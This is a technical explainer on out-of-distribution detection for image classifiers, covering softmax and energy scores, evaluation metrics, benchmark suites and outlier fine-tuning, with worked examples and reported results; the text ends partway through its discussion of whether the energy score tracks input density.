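# Energy scores and activation shaping for out-of-distribution detection

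## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained machine-learning model in use receives an input of a kind that its training data did not contain. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Most research on the task concerns image classifiers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the simple score that later methods try to beat. It also gave the task its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Later methods include energy scores, which condense a classifier's raw outputs into one number, and activation shaping, which edits the network's internal features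 before it computes those outputs.

Out-of-distribution detection is needed because a classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of K classes. A network trained on ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on) has no "none of these" option for a photograph of an apple. Its confidence often stays high on such images, so low confidence is not a reliable way to spot them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which a network trained on animals and vehicles gave a picture of a house number a confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for an image of the kind it was trained on.

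These errors come without warning. When a diagnostic model is confidently wrong about a disease it never learned, the doctor has no reason to take a second look. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) describes a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training set. The system can warn the driver if it flags the object as unknown, but otherwise the car may crash.

### From image to softmax score

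The network passes an image x through a stack of layers. The second-to-last layer outputs m numbers, called the penultimate activations, which form the feature vector h(x). Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on small images, and in that network m is 512. The activations are never negative because the network replaces negative values at that point with zero.

A single linear layer then turns the m activations into K raw outputs, the logits, one per class:

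$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here w_k is a list of m weights and b_k a constant, both learned in training. Each logit is thus a weighted sum of the activations, and an unusually large activation can push several logits up or down at once. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. To read them as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

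If an image's logits for three classes are 5, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the softmax score, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. A higher score counts as stronger evidence that the image is ID rather than OOD.

The example also shows why the score can mislead. The exponential grows so fast that a logit larger by 3 gets about 20 times the probability, so the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes, whatever the input. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their absolute size, which the energy score keeps. Subtracting 3 from each logit gives 2, −1 and −2 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also criticizes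 softmax for discarding absolute size, since two very different sets of logits can then have the same maximum probability.

The baseline still works better than you would expect from the 91% on noise. Detection only requires ID images to score higher than OOD images, however inflated both scores are. In the experiment with digits and noise, a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested against photographs of scenes, the figure was 95%.

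The softmax score is also attractive because it requires only a trained network and one forward pass. Methods that work on a trained network without further training are called post hoc. The basic energy score and the activation-shaping methods are post hoc. Other methods change the training itself, for instance by showing the network outlier images, which is much harder for someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

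### What counts as out-of-distribution

Semantic shift means that new classes appear, as when a system with no class for bicycles is shown a bicycle. Covariate shift means that the classes stay the same while conditions change, as when a system trained on daytime images is used at night. Both examples come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which treats the two shifts as independent, so one image may show either or both.

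Semantic shift and covariate shift call for different responses. The model should make no prediction when an input belongs to a new class, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states, because every label it can choose is wrong. Under covariate shift, the correct label is still available and the model should predict it. Work on energy scores and activation shaping addresses semantic shift, and Sun and colleagues explicitly limit their method to it.

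Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report finding no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, and propose one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large shared benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. The probabilities are over images and labels together, so a car is OOD for an animal classifier because the training distribution never produces a car labeled "car". Taken literally, the definition might also include a photograph of a dog so badly corrupted that the training distribution would never produce it. In practice the benchmark classifies images by label, so a blurry dog counts as ID. A variant of the test called full-spectrum detection adds such images to the ID data, and a good detector should accept them as ID.

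OOD images also differ in how closely they resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle from CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because the object is new but is shown in the same manner. A handwritten digit or a patch of woven texture is far-OOD because it differs both in subject and in low-level statistics such as colour and contrast. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD sets partly by picking up these low-level differences. It mostly can't do this with CIFAR-100, because its images come from the same larger collection as those in CIFAR-10.

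Zhang and colleagues sort the sets by content in this way only for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that closeness of meaning is ambiguous, so they sorted its sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because the sets were sorted by difficulty.

### Score, threshold and metrics

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold λ. It accepts the image x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise, so a higher score means the image is more likely ID. Practitioners usually set λ using ID data alone, at the level that lets 95% of ID images pass. This requires no knowledge of the OOD inputs, which nobody can list in advance.

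FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. An uninformative score would get 95%, because the detector would accept OOD images as often as ID images.

AUROC evaluates a detector across all values of the threshold λ. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as λ varies. This area equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, in which above 90% is excellent, 80% to 90% is good, and 70% to 80% is fair.

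As an invented example of both, suppose twenty ID images receive the even numbers from 2 to 40 as scores, and five OOD images receive 1, 3, 5, 9 and 29.

- **FPR95.** To accept 95% of the ID images, which is nineteen of twenty, the threshold must sit at 4. The OOD images with scores 5, 9 and 29 also pass. Three of five gives an FPR95 of 60%.
- **AUROC.** There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of an ID and an OOD image. The OOD image at 1 loses to all twenty ID images, the one at 3 to nineteen, the one at 5 to eighteen, the one at 9 to sixteen and the one at 29 to six. That makes 79 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 79%.

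If the score of one ID image drops from 4 to 0, the threshold has to fall to 2 and a fourth OOD image is accepted as ID. FPR95 rises to 80%, while AUROC falls only to 77%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images. With thousands of test images, a single image no longer matters, but the two metrics still measure different things, so a method can improve one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

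The third common metric, AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With ID as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of ID images that are accepted. At the threshold of 4 in the example, 19 of the 22 accepted images are ID, so precision is 86% at a recall of 95%. This precision is less impressive than it sounds, because four fifths of all the images were ID and even a random detector would have an AUPR of about 80%. AUPR depends on the mix of images in the test and on which class is treated as positive, so values from different set-ups are not comparable.

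FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. Under the second convention, the threshold must flag 95% of the OOD images, and the false positives are ID images wrongly flagged. In the example, this means flagging all five OOD images, including the one at 29. That threshold also flags fourteen of the twenty ID images, so FPR95 is 70%, compared with 60% under the first convention. AUROC is the same under both conventions. From here on, FPR95 always means the share of OOD images accepted.

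None of these metrics shows whether a sensible threshold exists. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* argues that the usual metrics take little account of the threshold, and proposes another that penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives some evidence for this concern. In its plots, the scores for ImageNet images and for pictures of striped textures overlap so much that no threshold separates them cleanly, even though the methods differ in AUROC. The same paper describes a model that is about as uncertain on trucks, a class it was trained on, as on dogs, which it was not trained on, so no score based on that uncertainty could separate the two.

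### The test suites

For all the main results, researchers train or download a classifier for one existing image dataset and use others as the out-of-distribution examples. Most of the published figures come from three such setups.

The oldest benchmark uses CIFAR-10 (10 classes) or CIFAR-100 (100 classes) as ID data, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its six OOD sets are Textures (surface patterns), SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), and three more sets of scene images called LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report averages over these six. Zhang and colleagues leave out LSUN-Resize because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so including it makes the average result look somewhat better than it should.

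Huang and Li (2021) built the second suite in *MOS* because they doubted that results on CIFAR would carry over to larger problems. They found that the softmax score's FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ImageNet classes in training increased from 50 to 1,000. The suite's ID data is ImageNet-1k, whose images have much higher resolution than CIFAR's. The OOD data consists of 10,000 iNaturalist images of 110 kinds of plant, 10,000 images from 50 classes of the scene database SUN, 10,000 from 50 classes of Places, and all 5,640 images of Textures. They picked the plant and scene classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet.

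The SUN and Places class lists overlap. Of the 50 SUN classes, 38 also appear by name in the Places list, such as badlands, cornfield, iceberg and rice paddy. Half of any four-set average therefore reflects similar pictures of outdoor scenery.

OpenOOD v1.5 is the third suite, and the only one of them to separate near-OOD from far-OOD:

| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
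| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less compute to experiment with. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. OpenImage-O comes from Google's Open Images collection.

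Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed ID classes. They reserve separate OOD images for tuning a method's settings, with classes that do not occur in the test, whereas several earlier papers had tuned on the test images themselves. By their count, most of the OOD sets in earlier work would be far-OOD.

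## How does the log-sum-exp of the logits become a detection score?

The energy score is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. Liu and colleagues derived it from energy-based models, which assign a single number, the energy, to every combination of their variables and are trained to give low energy to combinations that occur in the data. For a classifier, each combination is an image and a label.

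### From label energies to free energy

Write E(x, y) for the energy of image x with label y. The Gibbs distribution, a formula from statistical physics, converts the energies of the K labels into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T}}$$

A label with low energy gets a high probability. The temperature T is a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences in energy, and raising it evens them out. The denominator is called the partition function. It adds up the contributions of all K labels, so it depends only on the image. The Helmholtz free energy is −T times the natural logarithm of the partition function:

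$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-E(x,j)/T}$$

The lowest of the K energies contributes the largest term to the sum, so the free energy behaves like a soft minimum. One label with low energy is enough to make the free energy low.

A classifier outputs logits rather than energies, but softmax with a temperature has the same form as the Gibbs distribution:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}}$$

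The two formulas agree if E(x, y) = −f_y(x), so that a high logit means a low energy. The softmax denominator is then the partition function, and the free energy follows directly from the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}, \qquad S(x) = -E(x)$$

At T = 1, the energy score S(x) is the log-sum-exp of the logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials sum to 158.5, so S = log 158.5, or about 5.07. Liu and colleagues often use "energy score" for E(x) = −S(x), but their detector compares −E(x) with the threshold.

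Setting E(x, y) to −f_y(x) is a choice, because we could add any quantity c(x) that is the same for all labels without changing the label probabilities, since c(x) cancels between numerator and denominator. The derivation therefore explains where the formula comes from, but it does not establish whether S(x) tracks how probable the image itself is.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training already lowers the free energy of ID images. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. A gradient step on this loss raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the changes are +0.064, −0.047 and −0.017 times the step size. The energy score depends mostly on the largest logit,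 so it rises and the free energy falls.

If the third class were correct, the same rule would sharply lower the largest logit and the score would fall. The argument therefore holds for images that the network classifies correctly, which are usually most of the training set by the end of training. It also doesn't cover OOD images, whose scores could rise too, so experiments are needed to show that they rise less.

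### What the softmax score discards

Taking the logarithm of the softmax score gives an exact relation between it and the energy score at T = 1:

$$\log(\text{softmax score}) = \max_k f_k(x) - S(x)$$

For in-distribution images, the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be high. The softmax score depends only on their difference, so most of this shared signal cancels. Liu and colleagues therefore call the softmax score biased for detection.

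Two invented sets of logits show the cancellation:

| Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10.0005 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | 5.0005 |

Every logit in the second row is 5 lower than in the first, so both images have the same softmax probabilities. No softmax threshold can separate them, but an energy threshold of 7 accepts the first image and flags the second.

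We can't tell from the algebra which of the two images is OOD. The energy score only helps if ID images get larger logits. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* provides some evidence that they do. In its two-dimensional projections of features from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CUB, a dataset of bird species, the features of ID images were larger in magnitude than those of unfamiliar images. Doubling a feature vector doubles the logits, apart from the constants b_k.

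The house number with a softmax score of 0.99 is a real example of this. Its energy score was 7.11, while the CIFAR-10 image with a softmax score of 1.0 had an energy score of 11.19. The two images therefore differ by 0.01 in softmax score and by 4.08 in energy score. The scales differ, so the larger gap means little by itself, but the softmax scores of ID images cluster near 1, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between 0.99 and 1.0.

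### How close the score is to the largest logit

The relation above also gives the largest logit of the house number, which is 7.11 + log 0.99, or about 7.10. The largest logit alone would have separated this pair just as well. This is no accident, because the energy score can never be far from the largest logit. The sum of exponentials contains the largest one, and none of its K terms exceeds it. Taking logarithms gives

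$$\max_k f_k(x) \;\le\; S(x) \;\le\; \max_k f_k(x) + \log K$$

The upper bound on S exceeds the largest logit by 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. S reaches this bound only if all the logits are equal. The difference between S and the largest logit is −log(softmax score), which is 0.11 when the softmax score is 0.9 and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

The gap between the energy score and the largest logit grows as the network becomes less certain, so an image with an uncertain prediction can score higher than one with a confident prediction. For example, logits of 6, 6 and 6 give the three classes equal probability and have an energy score of 7.10, while logits of 7, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.8% and have a score of 7.00. The energy score measures the total strength of the evidence for the known classes and depends little on how that evidence is divided among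 them.

The energy score may have an advantage over the softmax score when there are many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that ImageNet has many classes that look alike. A network may split its probability among several of them because the exact class is hard to determine, even though the object is familiar. The softmax score can then wrongly flag an in-distribution image as out-of-distribution. For example, with logits of 8, 8 and 0, the softmax score is only 0.5, but the largest logit is 8 and the energy score is 8.69.

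Their remedy was the maximum-logit score, the largest logit before softmax. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 90.22%, barely above the softmax score's 90.08%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that increase came from artificial images of coloured blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types outside the training classes, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

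Liu and colleagues did not include the maximum-logit score in their comparisons, so their results can't show what the other K − 1 logits contribute. Later comparisons suggest that the contribution is small. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, report these FPR95 values for networks without any outlier training:

| ID data | Softmax score | Maximum logit | Energy score |
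|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.96% | 32.90% | 32.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.63% | 69.32% | 67.42% |
| ImageNet-200 | 58.23% | 51.62% | 51.94% |

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly identical AUROCs for the maximum logit and the energy score: 89.90% and 90.00% on CIFAR-10, and 80.14% and 80.15% on CIFAR-100. Most of the energy score's advantage over softmax therefore seems to come from keeping the absolute size of the logits, which the simpler maximum logit also does.

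### Results on networks without further training

Liu and colleagues first applied the energy score to a trained WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, without changing its weights. Each cell below shows the values for the softmax score and then the energy score, in percent.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
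| Textures | 59.28 → 52.79 | 88.50 → 85.22 | 83.29 → 79.41 | 73.34 → 76.28 |
| SVHN | 48.49 → 35.59 | 91.89 → 90.96 | 84.59 → 85.82 | 71.44 → 73.99 |
| Places365 | 59.48 → 40.14 | 88.20 → 89.89 | 82.84 → 80.56 | 73.78 → 75.44 |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80 → 8.26 | 95.65 → 98.35 | 66.54 → 35.32 | 83.79 → 93.53 |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15 → 27.58 | 91.37 → 94.24 | 82.42 → 79.47 | 75.38 → 79.23 |
| iSUN | 56.03 → 33.68 | 89.83 → 92.62 | 82.80 → 81.04 | 75.46 → 78.91 |
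| Average | 51.04 → 33.01 | 90.90 → 91.88 | 80.41 → 73.60 | 75.53 → 79.56 |

The main result is an 18.03-point drop in average FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Average AUROC rose by less than one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN even though FPR95 improved on both. The disagreement between the two metrics on Textures is large enough that the softmax score must be better at some stricter thresholds, where the detector accepts fewer than 95% of ID images. Softmax might therefore work better for someone who needs a strict detector for that kind of image.

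On CIFAR-100 the improvement was uneven across the test sets. FPR95 on LSUN-Crop fell by 31 points, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in the average. The mean improvement over the other five sets was under 2 points, and the result on SVHN got slightly worse. Even with the energy score, a detector on CIFAR-100 would accept nearly three out of four OOD images. A third network, trained on SVHN, already had a much lower average FPR95, which fell from 22.52% to 13.83%.

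The Mahalanobis detector did better than the energy score on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 54.04%. It models the features of each training class as a cluster and scores an image by its distance from the nearest cluster. The two detectors did well on different test sets. Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 21.23% on LSUN-Resize, where energy had 79.47%, but 91.18% on LSUN-Crop, where energy had 35.32%. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis had a worse average FPR95 than energy (37.08% against 33.01%) but a better average AUROC (93.27% against 91.88%). The comparison is not quite even, because Mahalanobis has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data, and the energy score has none at T = 1.

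Liu and colleagues also say that the energy score outperforms hybrid models, which train a classifier and a generative model together. That claim is generous without fine-tuning, because the energy score then roughly ties with JEM, the strongest of these models, though JEM is much harder to train. For a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN against JEM's 0.89, and 0.78 against 0.79 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Both had 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

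Error rates are also high on ImageNet networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests 14 of them, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The average FPR95 for scores based on the logits, including softmax, maximum logit and energy, was over 60%. The paper's explanation is that classifiers don't need to learn features that distinguish their classes from everything else. If the features lack that information, a better score computed from the logits can't recover it.

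### Why a higher temperature hurts

Liu and colleagues also varied T between 1 and 1,000 on the CIFAR-10 network and found that FPR95 increased with T. They explain that a high temperature makes the predictions more uniform and the energy scores harder to tell apart. The formula shows in more detail what happens. When T is large, e^{f/T} is close to 1 + f/T, and the score becomes approximately

$$S(x) \approx T \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i(x)$$

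The first term is the same for all images, so at high temperatures the mean logit determines their order. As T approaches zero, the score approaches the largest logit.

Suppose two images have logits 10, 2, 1 and 5, 4, 4, so both have a mean logit of 4.33. At T = 1 their energy scores are 10.00 and 5.55, but at T = 1,000 the scores differ by only 0.008. Tiny differences in the mean logit then determine the order of the scores, and FPR95 and AUROC depend only on that order. At T = 1,000, adding 0.1 to each of the second image's logits would give it the higher score.

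The mean logit is a poor guide to whether an image is OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits, but OOD images have a lower maximum logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the mean logit on networks that can give an image several labels. For a network trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.9% and the mean logit had an AUROC of 47.9%, slightly worse than chance.

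Cross-entropy training probably explains this. The negative gradients of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, as in +0.064, −0.047 and −0.017. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the last layer's weight vectors apart without changing their sum, so little of what that layer learns affects the mean logit.

A high temperature did help an earlier detector, ODIN, which combines it with a small change to the input image. ODIN applies the temperature to the softmax score. At large T, that score is approximately 1/K plus a multiple of the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit. This reveals differences in the logits that softmax at T = 1 had compressed into scores between 0.99 and 1. Wu and colleagues likewise describe the return from softmax towards the logits as the key to ODIN's success. The energy score does not compress those differences, so a high temperature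 does not help it in this way. At T = 1, it had an average FPR95 of 33.01% on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.71% for ODIN.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

If a network is trained without outliers, the gap between the energies of ID and OOD images may be small. Liu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the network to widen the gap, using a large collection of unlabelled outlier images, so this version of the method is not post hoc.

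Outlier Exposure, an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, already used such images. It trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes whenever it sees an outlier. Liu and colleagues replace this goal with one for the free energy, and add it to cross-entropy with a weight λ of 0.1:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \underset{\text{ID}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})\big]^2 + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))\big]^2$$

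Each term is a squared hinge. An ID image incurs a penalty only when its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only when its energy is below m_out. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the energy and the margin.

With the best settings for CIFAR-10, m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the loss penalizes ID images with energy scores below 23 and outliers with scores above 5. An ID image with a score of 11.19 is 11.81 too low, so its penalty is 11.81², or about 139. An outlier with a score of 7.11 is 2.11 too high, so its penalty is about 4.5. The ID penalty is much larger, so early in training the loss would mainly raise the scores of ID images.

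The margins for reproducing the method are best taken from the paper's appendix, because the main text swaps the search ranges. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out, which would mean that outliers should have lower energy than ID images. The appendix gives m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both, and these values fit the formula. The mistake would be easy to miss in practice. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, both images in the example above would already satisfy their margins, so both penalties would be zero and the fine-tuning would do nothing for them.

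Although only the gap between the two energies matters, training was steadier with two margins, which set a fixed target for each group. Liu and colleagues also tried a single hinge on the difference between the energies. The difference could become stable, but the energies themselves kept drifting.

For outliers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took ten passes through the training data. The average FPR95 over the six OOD sets was:

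| ID data | Energy score, no fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.01% | 8.53% | 3.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60% | 58.10% | 47.55% |
| SVHN | 13.83% | 4.03% | 2.45% |

Energy fine-tuning and Outlier Exposure used the same outliers and training schedule, so the comparison is fair. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from training on outliers, and the energy loss then removed more than half of the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100, most of the average improvement again came from one set, SVHN, where FPR95 dropped from 65.91% to 28.97%, while the other five sets improved by 4 to 7 points each. Mahalanobis averaged 54.04% on CIFAR-100 without fine-tuning the network, which beat Outlier Exposure.

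Fine-tuning hardly changed classification accuracy. Test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.16% to 4.87% in the results table (4.98% in the text), and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 24.04% to 24.58%. These figures come from a single fine-tuning run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### What later tests of outlier training found

Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated the energy fine-tuning and also measured accuracy on ID test images with added Gaussian noise, which Liu and colleagues had not done. They varied the outlier set as well, using ImageNet-RC (a shrunken version of ImageNet), TIN-597 (the outlier set that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for CIFAR) and ImageNet-800 (the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-200).

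| ID data | Outliers | FPR95 | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 32.45% | 96.11% | 87.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 3.61% | 96.10% | 79.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 19.36% | 95.38% | 83.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 67.42% | 80.99% | 55.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 13.47% | 80.53% | 48.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 26.87% | 79.94% | 50.00% |
| ImageNet-200 | none | 51.94% | 85.15% | 74.84% |
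| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 59.73% | 84.14% | 73.31% |

Fine-tuning again greatly improved detection on CIFAR-10 and preserved accuracy on clean images, but accuracy on noisy images fell by more than 8 points. The choice of outliers also matters. With TIN-597, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was five times as high as with ImageNet-RC, and AUROC was 87.51%, lower than before fine-tuning (89.34%). On ImageNet-200, fine-tuning made detection worse.

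Zhang, Feng and colleagues use the gradient to explain why training on outliers harms the classification of noisy images from known classes. To raise the energy of an outlier, gradient descent lowers each logit in proportion to its softmax probability, so the largest logit falls the most. The logits level out, and the network becomes uncertain about outliers, much like the uncertainty that Outlier Exposure trains for directly. Noisy images of known classes resemble some outliers, so the uncertainty spreads to them. The paper proves a bound of this kind for detectors based on softmax. For the energy loss, it offers the gradient argument and experiments, which are weaker support but consistent with the table.

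The weight λ controls how much accuracy the method gives up. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.001 reduced FPR95 from 20.57% to 13.54% and raised the error on noisy images only from 9.55% to 10.32%. At 0.1, the weight that Liu and colleagues used, FPR95 was 6.11% and the error was 24.38%. Much of the added error thus comes from lowering FPR95 by the last few points, so a user who cares about noisy inputs could choose a smaller weight.

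The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the network's overall uncertainty on outliers at its level before fine-tuning. When they added it to the energy loss, accuracy with noise on CIFAR-10 returned to 87.45% and FPR95 was 6.17%, but clean accuracy fell by almost a point. They were testing their own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

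Research on Outlier Exposure, which did not test the energy loss, also suggests that the benefit depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that Outlier Exposure with TIN-597 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. It improved detection on most OOD sets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the outliers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that the method nearly solves the small CIFAR-10 benchmarks but struggles on large ones. The paper attributes much of the early success to overlap between the training and test outliers in feature space. If that is right, the 3.32% that Liu and colleagues obtained may also be partly due to training on web images varied enough to cover the test sets.

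Much of the later work therefore tries to choose better outliers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) derives an upper bound on the detection error that falls as the outliers become more diverse. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes methods that pick informative outliers from a large pool, such as by clustering, and a version of the energy loss that balances the outliers across classes. Outliers collected from the web can accidentally include ID images, and *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) shows that Outlier Exposure performs worse when they do. Even correct outliers may share minor features with the training classes. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) suggests that the energy penalty tends to suppress these ID features, though less in fine-tuning than in training from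 scratch.

Wu and colleagues object to the loss itself. If a Gibbs distribution covers images as well as labels, the probability of an image is e^{−E(x)} divided by a constant Z, the sum of e^{−E} over all possible images. For a trained network, Z is the same for every image, so leaving it out does not affect the ranking. During fine-tuning, Z changes with the weights, and Wu and colleagues show that their estimate of it fluctuates strongly. Lowering the energy of ID images then no longer guarantees that the model assigns them a higher probability. Their replacement loss uses only the difference between two energies, so Z cancels. This is the kind of loss that Liu and colleagues had abandoned because the energies drifted, but with a smooth function in place of the hinge.

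They also do without collected outliers. They take ID images and rotate them, blur them, cut out patches, shuffle their parts or otherwise distort them, and train the network to give these versions higher energy. The average AUROC over six OOD sets, for a ResNet-18, was:

| ID data | No fine-tuning | Two hinges, distorted images | New loss, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 96.22% | 96.30% |
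| CIFAR-100 | 80.15% | 83.32% | 88.03% |

The distorted images accounted for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, where the new loss added only 0.08 points. On CIFAR-100, the new loss added almost 5 points. Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a point of the original network's in both cases. But when the CIFAR-100 network had to detect CIFAR-10 images, a near-OOD test, AUROC fell from 79.05% without fine-tuning to 77.43% with the two hinges and 75.22% with the new loss.

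## Does the energy score measure how probable an input is?

Liu and colleagues support the energy score with test results and with a theoretical claim that it follows the probability density of images, which is high where the training distribution produces many images and low where it produces few. The claim holds only for a density that the network itself defines, and ordinary classifier training gives little reason to expect that density to match the real one. If the two matched, a threshold on the score would flag exactly the images that the training distribution rarely produces.

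### Where the claim comes from

The claim uses the Gibbs distribution over images as well as labels, as Wu and colleagues do in their objection to the fine-tuning loss. At T = 1, the density of an image is

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{S(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p_\theta(x) = S(x) - \log Z$$

Z is again a constant that does not affect the ranking, so a higher score means a higher density. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score is "linearly aligned" with the logarithm of the density.

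The algebra is correct, but p_θ is the density defined by the network's weights θ. The same formula would turn any other function of an image, such as its average brightness, into a density that always rises and falls with that function. Detection depends on whether p_θ resembles the density of the training data.

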